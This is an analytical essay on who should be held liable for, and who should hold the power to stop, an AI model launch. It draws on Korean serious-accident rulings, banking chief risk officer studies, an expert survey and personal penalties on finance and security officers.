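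The next important ruling concerned a more senior person, the chairman of a corporate group. On 29 January 2022, two days after the Act took effect, a collapse at a Sampyo Industry quarry buried three workers. Prosecutors charged the group's chairman, arguing that substantial and final authority mattered more than titles (Asia Economy's *Prosecutors Indict Sampo Chairman in Quarry Death Case, the First under the*). They noted that the chairman received regular reports and sometimes gave direct orders. In February 2026 the court decided that the chief executive is normally the responsible manager. Someone else is responsible instead only if they run the business so closely that the chief executive cannot, or can hardly, perform the legal duties (Shin & Kim's *대표이사가 아닌 계열사 총괄회장은 특수한 경우가 아닌 이상, 중대재해처벌법상 경영책임자에 해당하지 않는다는*, 2026). A powerful owner could influence many decisions without meeting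 that standard.

### The Supreme Court's test

The Supreme Court gave its first criteria on 20 October 2026, in a case about a fire that killed 23 people at Aricell, a lithium battery maker, in June 2024. Batteries had exploded three times between late 2021 and early 2022, and another exploded two days before the fire. The company still moved batteries from the same production period into the workshop and stacked them there. Park Soon-kwan, the chief executive, left daily operations to his son, Park Joong-un, the general manager, so the courts had to decide whether the son, rather than his father, was the responsible manager.

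The trial court had decided that he was not. It found that the father had controlled the company since its early days and was directly involved in borrowing, hiring and winning orders. He also read weekly reports and gave instructions by phone and messaging app when he thought a matter needed his judgment. Under the trial court's rule, as Shin & Kim summarise it, a safety manager cannot be the responsible manager if the chief executive keeps the final safety decision and the manager cannot independently decide on organisation, staff and budget.

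The Supreme Court agreed, and *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026) reports its reasoning. The responsible manager is whoever really runs the business and makes the final decisions on its organisation, staff and budget, whatever their title. A safety officer can take on the role only if the chief executive has delegated comparable authority over safety and the officer makes the final decisions within an allotted staff and budget. Judges must determine this from what happened in practice, including who gave orders, supervised and signed approvals. If nobody qualifies, the chief executive alone is liable. Even if a safety officer does, the chief executive remains liable for matters that the officer could not decide alone and on which the chief executive inevitably had the final say.

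The court also rejected the defence that Aricell had written rules for assessing risks. Those rules did not deal specifically with the danger of lithium, and the company had stopped carrying out assessments in 2023. An AI company that published a general safety policy but skipped the tests for the model in question could not expect to satisfy a court that reasoned this way.

If a legislature applied the Korean test to AI launches, OpenAI's chief executive would probably remain the liable person, rather than its head of preparedness, because management decides on launches. Even a safety lead with full control over testing would lack the final say on a release date that affects the whole company's revenue. Liability would move to the safety lead only if the company let them decide on the release and the chief executive stayed out of the decision in practice.

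### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. That blame lands too low, usually on the nearest human, who had only limited control over what the system did.

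One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but a control room light suggested that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Official accounts and the press put much of the blame on the operators for misreading a situation that the designers had made hard to understand. Elish found a similar pattern after Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automation had to take over in an emergency.

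Comparing a safety lead to an operator is imperfect, because the lead does not control the model when the harm happens and may have spent months studying the danger. But the safety lead has the title most clearly connected to the failure. Blaming that person lets the company present the disaster as one employee's mistake and leave its launch approval process unchanged.

Korean court sentences in 2026 show how much blame can fall on people below the top of a company. The table draws on Asia Economy's *Court: "The person responsible is the CEO"* for the quarry; Jung (2026), *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*, and 최 for the battery factory; 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026) for the cargo firm; and 김 (2026), *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*, for the steel plant.

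| Accident | Result for the most senior defendant charged under the Act | Results for people below them |
|---|---|---|
| Sampyo quarry collapse | Group chairman not the responsible manager | Headquarters safety head: two years, suspended. Three site officials: suspended terms |
| Aricell battery fire | Chief executive: four years in prison | General manager: seven years in prison. Two safety staff: 18 months each, suspended |
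| Death at an Incheon air cargo firm | Chief executive acquitted | Safety manager and crew leader: suspended terms |
| Deaths at SeAH Besteel's Gunsan plant | Former chief executive: two years, suspended | Former plant manager: two years, suspended |

At the quarry and the cargo firm, the safety managers received criminal sentences while the most senior defendant went free. At Aricell, the son who ran the plant received a longer sentence than the father who had final authority, although the charges against them differed. These results alone do not prove scapegoating, because the courts convicted the safety staff of breaching ordinary safety law or of negligence, and a manager who ignores a hazard they could have fixed deserves some blame. To decide whether a manager was a scapegoat, a court would have to ask whether they had the authority to stop the work.

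An Australian court considered almost that question about Al-Hasani, a project manager whom prosecutors had charged as an officer of the road contractor Kenoss. Employment Law Worldview's *Managers in Australia beware the price of seniority may be personal liability* reports that he could not hire or dismiss staff, commit company money to projects or sign off tenders. The powers he lacked are close to the powers over staff and budget that the Korean judges looked for. The court concluded that he was not an officer, and found Kenoss guilty.

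### Chief executives who did not know

The most obvious objection to punishing chief executives is that they can claim ignorance. An executive of a company with thousands of employees will not see most test results. A law that punishes only those who knew about a danger also encourages executives to avoid finding out, for example by asking for oral briefings or reading only summaries.

Legislators can make it an offence for executives not to ask about risks. After a stevedore died on a container ship, the District Court of New Zealand (2024) convicted Anthony Gibson, the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, of failing in an officer's duty of due diligence, which includes finding out how the company manages its risks. The High Court dismissed his appeal in March 2026. According to HRD's *Corporate officers must look inward after landmark safety conviction*, he was the first senior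 executive of a large, complex organisation to be convicted under such laws in New Zealand or Australia.

A related defence had already failed in Australia. After a worker died in an explosion while cleaning a tank at Owens Container Services, the chief executive argued that he had been unable to influence the conduct and had exercised due diligence, but the court convicted him in 2006, according to Mondaq's *Director convicted over hand severed at work*.

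The burden of proof affects how well such duties work. The British government proposed dropping the reversed burden of proof for senior bankers before their new regime had started. The head of the Prudential Regulation Authority argued that the substance of their duty would stay the same. Lord Eatwell, quoted by Reuters Events, asked in the House of Lords why, in that case, the government was bothering to amend the law. Without the reversed burden, a regulator has to reconstruct what the chief executive could have known. A written warning from the safety lead makes this far easier, as does a rule that the warning must reach the chief executive before a launch.

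### Duties that only the safety lead can perform

A chief executive can decide whether to release a model but usually cannot tell whether the tests were sound. If the safety lead's team uses the wrong test, ignores an odd result or writes a misleading summary, even a careful chief executive may unknowingly approve a dangerous launch. Punishing only the final decision-maker would excuse the safety lead, the one person able to prevent the mistake.

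The law can separate the duty to test and report from the duty to decide. Korean courts can convict safety staff of their own negligence whether or not they are the responsible manager. The appeal court in the Aricell case acquitted a production worker because he had no duty to decide on safety measures after the explosion two days before the fire, as 최 reports, but it upheld part of the negligence convictions of three others. An AI safety lead could likewise be liable for hiding a bad test result, and a chief executive for launching despite one.

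The division is harder to apply when the evidence is ambiguous. A safety lead might report a 5% chance of serious misuse when other experts would have said 20%, and nobody could prove afterwards that the estimate was careless. The SEC's approach to compliance officers partly solves this. Pacella notes that the SEC does not want regulators to second-guess good-faith judgments that an officer made after reasonable inquiry, even if they turn out badly. This protects officers who make honest mistakes, but it also lets some poor work go unpunished.

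Tying liability to power also gives safety leads a reason to refuse power. A lead who can only advise is safe from most of the penalties described here, but one who accepts the right to block a launch may have to explain why they did not use it. In Korea, companies have a reason to give the lead power, since a chief executive who wants protection must hand over real authority. The two sides could agree that the safety lead will have full authority on paper but quietly defer to the chief executive. Korean judges would have to detect this from the record of who gave orders and signed approvals.

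### When liability reaches nobody

Holding a company liable can leave no individual accountable. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and Aricell's fine of 800 million won came to about 35 million won, or roughly $25,000, for each person killed. Laws that assign liability to the real decision-maker can have the same result. The Yeoju court acquitted the chief executive because the safety officer held the power, but it did not convict the safety officer, whom prosecutors would have had to charge separately.

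Directors are especially hard to hold liable. Delaware is the legal home of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies. Under the state's 1996 *Caremark* decision, shareholders can sue directors who made no effort to monitor a critical risk or knowingly ignored warnings about it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board had no regular process for overseeing food safety. A board that receives safety reports, discusses them and then approves a bad launch would usually avoid liability. Even if a claim succeeded, the damages would go to the company, not to the victims.

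The Korean Supreme Court treats the chief executive as the responsible manager unless somebody else has real authority over safety, so a vague organisation chart does not help anyone escape liability. This default settles whom prosecutors should charge, but not how severe the punishment is. *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* (장, 2026) reported in October 2026 that nine in ten defendants who received prison terms at first instance under the Act had them suspended.

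Even so, the threat of punishment appears to have changed how companies spend money. 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reports that safety budgets have grown faster than research budgets as chief executives' legal risk has risen. Many companies had previously spent more on lawyers and compensation after accidents than on preventing them. Fatal accidents have still stayed above 800 a year. But smaller companies came under the Act only in 2024, and nobody knows how many people would have died without it, so the figures don't show whether punishing chief executives saves lives.

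## The case for moving the power to stop a launch away from the chief executive

Heavier penalties may persuade chief executives to spend more on safety, but they leave the decision with the person who usually gains most from a launch. The alternative is to give the power to stop a launch to someone who loses little by waiting. That person needs a much smaller penalty than a chief executive, or none at all, to stop an unsafe launch.

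The most a court can take from one person is their savings, career and liberty. That may deter a careless employer, but it is tiny beside the damage that a very capable model could do. Courts also act only after the harm has happened, while the power to stop a launch can prevent it. Giving the safety lead that power would be fairer to them too, because they would be answering for a launch they had been free to prevent.

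### An officer, a committee or a regulator

Banks have the most developed version of an independent officer, the chief risk officer, who oversees a bank's risk-taking independently of the people who take the risks. That independence depends largely on who controls the officer's job. James Lam, who chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, wanted a written rule requiring the chief executive to get the committee's consent before hiring or dismissing the chief risk officer or changing their pay, according to Banking Dive. Lam thought Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had lacked a strong, independent officer.

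An AI company that copied this arrangement would require the safety lead's signature on every major release and let the board decide the lead's pay and tenure. It would also have to consider the lead's shares, because a lead with a large shareholding has some of the same reasons to launch as the chief executive. OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness offered equity, which a successful launch could make more valuable.

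Giving the decision to a board committee would take it out of employees' hands altogether. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, requires large banks to have a risk committee made up of directors, with an independent chair and at least one expert in risk management. The committee must meet at least once a quarter. An AI company would need a committee that could convene within days, because one that met only quarterly could not rule on a launch planned for the following week. Williams and Freund suggest a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic's board would sign off the company's most capable models.

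The most radical option is to give the power to stop a launch to an outside body whose staff do not depend on the company for their jobs. American drug makers, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. No outside body has a similar power over AI models in Britain.

The table applies each option to the invented launch, in which the safety team finds a flaw six days before the release date.

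| Who can stop the launch | What happens in the last six days | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent officer | The safety lead refuses to sign, and the chief executive has to ask the board for an override | The board sides with the chief executive, or later replaces the lead |
| Board committee | The safety lead reports the flaw, and the directors vote before Tuesday | The directors rely on management to explain how serious the flaw is |
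| Outside body | The company submits its test results and waits for approval | The reviewers lack the expertise to spot the flaw, or take months to approve a harmless model |

A safety lead who loses nothing by waiting may wait too often, and having the final say would let them block launches they could otherwise only object to. Delays also hurt people outside the company, because a model that helps doctors or finds security holes is no use to anyone until it is released. Meanwhile, a rival with weaker safeguards may win the customers.

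Moving the power would also create a new mismatch between accountability and authority. The chief executive would answer to shareholders for revenue while somebody else decided when the company could launch its main product. The textbook version of Fayol's principle rules out such a mismatch for chief executives as well as safety leads. Letting the board override the safety lead with written reasons would ease both problems, but the lead's power would depend on the board's judgment.

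### What AI experts supported in 2023

AI governance researchers have favoured borrowing governance practices from banks for some time. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. They received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023, about half of them from people who worked at such companies.

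Of the 38 people who rated whether companies should have a chief risk officer, 78.9% agreed, as did 81.1% of the 37 who rated whether they should have a board risk committee. Only one person disagreed with having the officer and two with having the committee, while roughly one in ten did not know. This support was modest by the survey's standards, since the average statement won 85.2% agreement. Schuett and colleagues suspected that people agreed more readily because the statements were abstract.

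The statements were about whether the officer and the committee should exist, so someone could agree with both and still want the chief executive to make the final decision. The proposal closest to moving that power came from a single respondent, who suggested controls to prevent any one person or group from deploying an advanced system after the company's own governance process had found it potentially harmful or illegal.

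Respondents were less enthusiastic about involving governments, with 72.5% agreeing that companies should notify a state body before deployment, a much weaker step than asking its permission. On a scale from −2 to 2, people at AI companies gave notification an average rating of 0.5, while academics gave it 1.5. The company respondents rated a board risk committee at 1.6, and academics rated it at 1.0. People in the industry may prefer an internal check, but the groups were too small to be sure, and the difference on notification was not statistically significant.

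### What happened at banks

The survey measures opinion, and AI companies do not yet have the track record needed to test that opinion. Banks have one, because they adopted chief risk officers and risk committees at different times and then went through a severe crisis.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how 372 American banks were governed in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. For 85 of the larger banks, they could also see whom the chief risk officer reported to. Seven had the officer report directly to the board, and six to the chief executive.

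Aebi and colleagues compared banks whose risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive with banks that had neither arrangement. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks where the officer reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity over 2007 and 2008 was 9.5 points higher and 16.6 points lower, respectively.

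These effects are suspiciously large. The gap between the two reporting lines is 52 points, twice the 26% that the average bank in the group lost. The reporting line alone is unlikely to explain such a gap, and with seven banks on one side and six on the other, a couple of unusual banks could shift the result considerably. Boards that insisted on hearing from the risk officer directly were probably more cautious in other ways too. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they could not statistically rule out such hidden differences.

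Their other results give less support for relying on a board. Having a chief risk officer among the top executives made no significant difference to returns. Banks with a risk committee had returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns nearly 5 points higher. On those figures, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year for its bank to do better than one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors did no better and in some tests did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggested that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time.

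An AI company's directors could push in the same direction, with worse consequences for outsiders. Shareholders bear a large part of a bank's trading losses, so a board that serves them has some reason to be careful. But an AI company's shareholders would bear very little of the harm if a stranger used its model to make a toxin.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied large bank holding companies, the parent firms that own banks, from 1995 to 2010, using a sample that began with 74 companies. It measured the strength of their risk management with an index that combined the chief risk officer's status with features of the committee that oversaw risk, such as its members' financial experience. Companies with a higher score had a higher return on assets and lower tail risk, the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Those that scored well before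 the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

*The Hazards of Expert Control*, a sociological study by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), examined why the 157 largest American banks bought more new and untested kinds of derivatives between 1995 and 2010 after appointing chief risk officers to control risk. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on another asset. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer used substantially more of the riskiest derivatives but no more of the safer ones, such as futures. This suggests that the officers were not simply joining banks that traded more of everything.

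Pernell, Jung and Dobbin offered two explanations. The first was that risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when few people worried about catastrophe, and had responded by presenting themselves as experts in maximizing profit for a given level of risk. When banks promoted them, they kept pursuing that aim and saw complex derivatives as the right tool. The second, which the researchers called "organizational licensing", was that the appointments encouraged managers on the trading desks to relax, since controlling risk now looked like somebody else's job.

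### When the law required a risk officer

Dodd-Frank allowed a better test by forcing some banks to adopt structures they had not chosen. Banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to form a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. During that time, a new law required banks above certain sizes to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. The study compared the change in risk at banks that lacked these when the law passed with the change at banks that already had them. It also compared banks just above each size threshold with similar banks just below it, where the requirement did not apply. Neither test found that risk committees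 affected risk. The first test found weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk, and the second found no effect.

Banks became less risky overall after the law passed, but those that had to add a committee or an officer did not improve more than the others. Many seem to have become better at writing about risk. The average bank used the word "risk" 170 times in its annual report for 2005 and 322 times ten years later.

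*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) also found no improvement at banks that formed committees because the law required them to. Banks that had set up a committee voluntarily had lower tail risk, although their share prices were more volatile day to day. Those whose voluntary committees had more risk expertise also held fewer impaired assets and earned more for the risk they took.

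Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees, who described questioning management closely and dealing directly with senior risk staff. The chairs complained that work required by regulators took up much of the time they had for this. Committee chairs have a reason to describe their work as useful, so the interviews are weaker evidence than the accounts, but the complaint about time is more believable. Similarly, a law that gave an AI company's safety committee a long list of reports to approve could leave it less able to question a particular launch.

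A bank can have the recommended risk structures and still lose a lot of money. JPMorgan Chase had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when a flawed trading strategy in its London office cost it $6 billion, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012).

The evidence for outside supervision comes from banking, where Congress loosened the oversight of many large banks in 2018. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, tracked bank holding companies from early 2015 to early 2020 and found that risk rose at the large ones that benefited, as did the danger they posed to the wider financial system. These banks also became more profitable, and their compliance costs fell. Bank supervisors do not normally approve individual trades, so this result supports continuous supervision better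 than it supports a regulator who signs off each AI model. The 2018 law also shows that supervisory power can be fragile, since Congress passed it less than eight years after Dodd-Frank.

### Why the findings can all be true

The studies conflict most directly over derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with strong risk functions traded fewer of them, while Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks with a chief risk officer used more of the riskiest kinds. But Ellul and Yerramilli defined chief risk officer so broadly that every company in their sample had one by 2008, so they were in effect comparing strong risk functions with weak ones, while Pernell, Jung and Dobbin compared banks that had the post with banks that did not. Appointing an officer could increase risky trading at the average bank even if banks with the strongest officers did less of it.

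Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that having a bank executive with "risk" in their title had little effect in either direction, as one would expect if the title carried no authority. They couldn't tell whether that person had the power to stop a trade or direct access to the committee. Their study is therefore good evidence against requiring the post, but little evidence about requiring that its holder have authority.

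Authority alone is not enough. The chief risk officers whom Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied had gained considerable influence, and apparently used it to encourage risk because they thought their job was to maximize returns. Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered whether the Canadian officers saw their job differently or whether chief executives and investors kept them in line. An AI safety lead whose bonus depended on shipping models safely and on time could come to encourage risk too, especially if the company defined success as finding a way to approve each launch.

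The remaining difference is who chose the arrangement. A board that voluntarily sets up a strong risk committee was probably already worried about risk, so some of the benefit that Stulz and colleagues found may come from that concern rather than from the committee. Likewise, if an AI company with an independent safety committee has fewer accidents, it may simply be a more careful company, and forcing its rivals to copy the committee might achieve nothing.

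The bank evidence modestly supports giving an officer power and direct access to the board, if the officer's job is to prevent harm and their pay does not depend on taking risks. It gives almost no support to a law that requires only a title and a committee. None of these studies tested the strongest proposal, a veto that the chief executive cannot override.

### The argument for keeping safety inside research

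Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made the opposite case in July 2026, when the company put its safety teams under a single head of research and safety. He told staff in a memo that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

This is a serious argument, because a final checkpoint is a bad time to find a problem. By then the company has paid for the training and announced a date, and everyone involved wants to finish. In the invented launch, a safety researcher working with the training team might have noticed months earlier that the model was learning too much about toxins. The team could then have removed the relevant data and avoided the fight over a two-week delay.

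Researchers outside the project also know less about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an article whose central claim OpenAI disputes, acknowledged that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings instead of acting on them. Putting specialists in biology and hacking beside the engineers brings the analysis closer to the people who can fix the problem. Many security departments have made the same change and consider it an improvement.

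Critics reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product. Its manager is also responsible for the models' progress, so a safety researcher who wants a delay has to persuade someone whose work would suffer.

The two sides focus on different parts of the same calculation. Integration could reduce *p*, the chance that a finished model causes harm if the company launches it. A separate reporting line could raise *a*, the chance that an objection stops the launch. If the safety lead always objects when there is a danger, the remaining chance of harm is *p* × (1 − *a*). The figures in the table are invented.

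| Arrangement | *p* | *a* | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team with little influence | 10% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Separate team with real leverage | 10% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Integrated team that halves the danger | 5% | 0.2 | 4% |
| Integrated team that removes most of the danger | 2% | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| Integrated team plus an independent officer with leverage | 5% | 0.8 | 1% |

If *a* stays at 0.2, integration has to cut the danger by more than three-quarters to beat a separate team with real leverage. A cut that large is difficult but possible for a problem that better training data can remove, and much less likely for dangers that appear only when someone tests the finished model. An integrated team might also lose influence over launches, since its members depend on the research managers for promotion. But the comparison favors the separate team by assuming that it notices every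 danger, when a team that sees the model only in the last few weeks will miss some.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin give evidence that trading managers became less careful about risk once a separate officer was in charge of it, which is a good reason to make researchers responsible for the safety of their own models. But the officers had come to see their work as helping the bank make money, and safety researchers who spend every day with a product team could come to see theirs as helping it launch.

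A company can have both arrangements. One respondent in the survey by Schuett and colleagues suggested the "three lines of defense", a scheme common in banking in which the people who take the risks manage them first, an independent risk function checks their work, and internal auditors examine both. At an AI company, safety researchers inside the training team could prevent problems early, while a safety lead outside it decided whether to sign the release. The lead would need enough staff to rerun important tests, since otherwise they would have to rely on what the research team told them. Hiring that staff may be the hardest part, because few people have the necessary skills and the research team will want them too.

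### What data from AI companies would settle it

Companies could start by recording when safety staff first raised each problem, whom they reported to, what they asked for and what changed. Counting objections alone would be misleading. If late objections fall after a company moves safety into research, researchers may be fixing problems earlier, or safety staff may have given up objecting.

If Chen is right, the records should show more design changes months before release and fewer flaws found by outsiders afterwards. If his critics are right, the number of early changes should stay flat, and safety staff will already have known about some of the flaws that outsiders find. The number of flaws that staff already knew about would be the most informative figure, and the one companies will be least willing to publish.

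OpenAI's reorganisation allows a before-and-after comparison within one company, with other developers as a rough control. The comparison would be imperfect because the models are changing quickly, and a more capable model can be more dangerous under any organisation chart. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company considers a critical threshold. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who made that decision. The slowdown would support Chen's position if the safety staff inside research asked for it and management agreed, but would support his critics if management acted only after pressure from the board or outsiders.

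Serious accidents are too rare to compare directly. A company that launches 12 models a year, each with a 10% chance of causing harm, would expect 1.2 harmful launches a year. Halving the risk would reduce that to 0.6, a difference too small to detect in a single year. Researchers would need data in the same form from several companies on more common events, such as the number of serious flaws that independent testers find in the first month after release.

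They would also need to know who had the final say on each launch and the reasons for any override. Starting in 2028, Illinois auditors could ask for this information, because they will already have to assess how companies empower their senior staff.

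## Who was punished after failures in finance and cybersecurity

AI companies have had too few serious accidents to show who gets blamed for them. Banks and corporate security departments have had many serious failures, and their risk, compliance and security chiefs hold jobs much like an AI safety lead's. If blame usually falls on people who lacked the power to prevent a failure, the cases of these chiefs should show it.

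An officer who cannot stop a bad decision can still refuse to lie about it. Fining the officer for lying is therefore not scapegoating, even when the boss who made the decision goes unpunished.

### HBOS

HBOS was a large British bank that lent heavily to property companies and nearly collapsed in 2008, when Lloyds agreed to take it over and the government put in billions of pounds. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk from 2002, had warned that the sales culture was out of control. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him in late 2004. When Moore told MPs about this in February 2009, Crosby denied doing anything wrong but resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator. KPMG, the bank's auditor, had investigated Moore's complaints and rejected them.

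If Moore's account is right, HBOS retaliated against him for a warning. It was not blaming him for the collapse, which came four years after he lost his job. He had worried mostly about how staff sold products to ordinary customers, while the largest losses came from corporate loans, so HBOS might have failed even if Crosby had listened.

In September 2012 the FSA fined Peter Cummings £500,000 and banned him from the industry for life over the corporate loans made by the HBOS division he ran. Cummings could have slowed the lending, so he was not a powerless scapegoat. But he complained that the FSA had investigated nobody else at HBOS, and he had a point, because Crosby had led the bank until 2006 and Andy Hornby had led it from then until the rescue.

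In a 2015 review, the barrister Andrew Green called the FSA's decision-making "materially flawed", according to The Independent's *Bank and FCA end probe into HBOS bankers with no action*. Regulators opened new investigations in 2016. The FCA explained that the legal time limit for fines had passed by then, so regulators could only consider banning people from future jobs. They collected more than two million documents and closed the investigations in 2022 without acting against anyone. Crosby and Hornby, both named in City AM's *HBOS*, therefore faced no regulatory penalty. The investigations cost the regulators about £7.2 million, according to the Bank of England's *Cost of the investigations into HBOS Senior Managers* (2022).

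That result doesn't clear the two chief executives of responsibility for the collapse. The regulators had to decide whether each person was fit for a senior job in the future, and the evidence was up to 20 years old.

### TSB's chief information officer

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, all 550 branches had problems, and some of the trouble lasted for months. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, £81,620 in April 2023, after a 30% discount for settling.

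Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the move, and for the risk that it would disrupt the bank. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), he assured his colleagues that SABIS, the IT supplier owned by TSB's Spanish parent, was ready to run the platform. He relied on a letter that SABIS wrote before some tests were finished. Parts of the letter and of the supplier confirmations behind it were closer to statements of good intention than of fact. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' promises. The board never received the letter.

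Abarca could probably have delayed the launch. He had been "instrumental" in postponing it in 2017, and the memo recommending that TSB go ahead included his personal attestation. Refusing to sign would at least have forced a discussion. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the PRA made its findings against him directly, for giving the board an assurance he should not have given in that way. The PRA did not blame him for his staff's mistakes.

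Abarca was still one of several people who could have stopped the migration. The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. That was about 600 times Abarca's fine. They announced no penalty for Paul Pester, the chief executive, who left in September 2018. An AI safety lead who tells the board that a contractor's tests are sound without checking them would be in much the same position as Abarca.

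### Bank of Beirut and MoneyGram

In 2010 and 2011, British regulators told the London-based Bank of Beirut to improve its controls against financial crime. Anthony Wills, its compliance officer, had to carry out some of the changes and report progress. He failed to tell the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) about delays and knowingly gave it wrong information several times. Michael Allin, the internal auditor, assured the regulator that the bank had finished every action, although he had not reviewed the work and knew two were incomplete. In March 2015 the FCA fined Wills £19,600, Allin £9,900 and the bank £2.1 million (Pinsent Masons, 2015).

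Wills said he lacked the staff to do the job and that senior management had pressed him to be "careful" with the regulator. The FCA held him responsible for his false statements. It accepted that managers had influenced both men but held that this did not excuse either man, and it fined none of those managers in that action. Wills could not have completed the programme without more resources, but he could have told the FCA that it was late. Pinsent Masons asks what an officer in his position should do if managers insist on misleading the regulator, and suggests only whistleblowing or resignation.

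Thomas Haider, who ran compliance at the American money transfer company MoneyGram until 2008, had more power than Wills. Some of the company's agents were helping fraudsters who tricked people into wiring them money. In 2014 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider personally for failing to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme. He fought it, but a federal judge ruled in January 2016 that the government could hold individual compliance officers responsible for such failures. In May 2017 he settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work, as Pacella recounts. He also accepted responsibility for several weaknesses in the programme, including his failure to close outlets after seeing strong evidence that they were complicit in fraud.

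David (2017), in *Compliance officer liability*, mentions anecdotal reports that Haider was a scapegoat for more senior people. FinCEN maintained that he had the authority to close the outlets and didn't use it. Sales staff had a reason to resist closures, and the case settled before any court decided how much authority he had in practice. If FinCEN was right, Haider had something close to a right to block, which many AI safety leads lack.

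### Uber, SolarWinds and Twitter

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had taken user data, which turned out to cover about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the agency under oath ten days before. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, knew about the breach and supported this response. His successor disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed Sullivan.

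A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, though prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison. The judge questioned why Kalanick faced no charges. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The jury convicted Sullivan over the cover-up, which he had organised himself, though many security chiefs saw the prosecution as a threat to anyone who is hacked. He could have told the FTC. It was unfair, however, that the chief executive, who had known of the payment, was not charged.

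The case against Timothy Brown, the security chief of the software company SolarWinds, was much weaker. Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to a SolarWinds product, and the company discovered the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Brown, but no other individual, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. According to the SEC, Brown had warned colleagues in internal presentations that the company's critical assets were vulnerable, while a statement on its website described sound practices. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the claim about the website statement proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

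The SEC used Brown's warnings as evidence that he knew the public statement was false. This could lead other officers to put fewer warnings in writing. A safety lead's best defence is usually a written record, so it is safer to keep writing warnings and to refuse to approve public claims that contradict them.

Twitter's security, privacy and compliance chiefs left before anyone could blame them. In May 2022, the FTC tightened an existing order on the company's privacy and security practices and imposed a $150 million penalty. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and quickly cut staff and launched new features. In the second week of November, chief information security officer Lea Kissner, chief privacy officer Damien Kieran and chief compliance officer Marianne Fogarty resigned. A company lawyer warned colleagues that engineers might have to certify compliance with the order themselves.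 Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, told staff that compliance was the company's obligation and that they would not go to jail over it.

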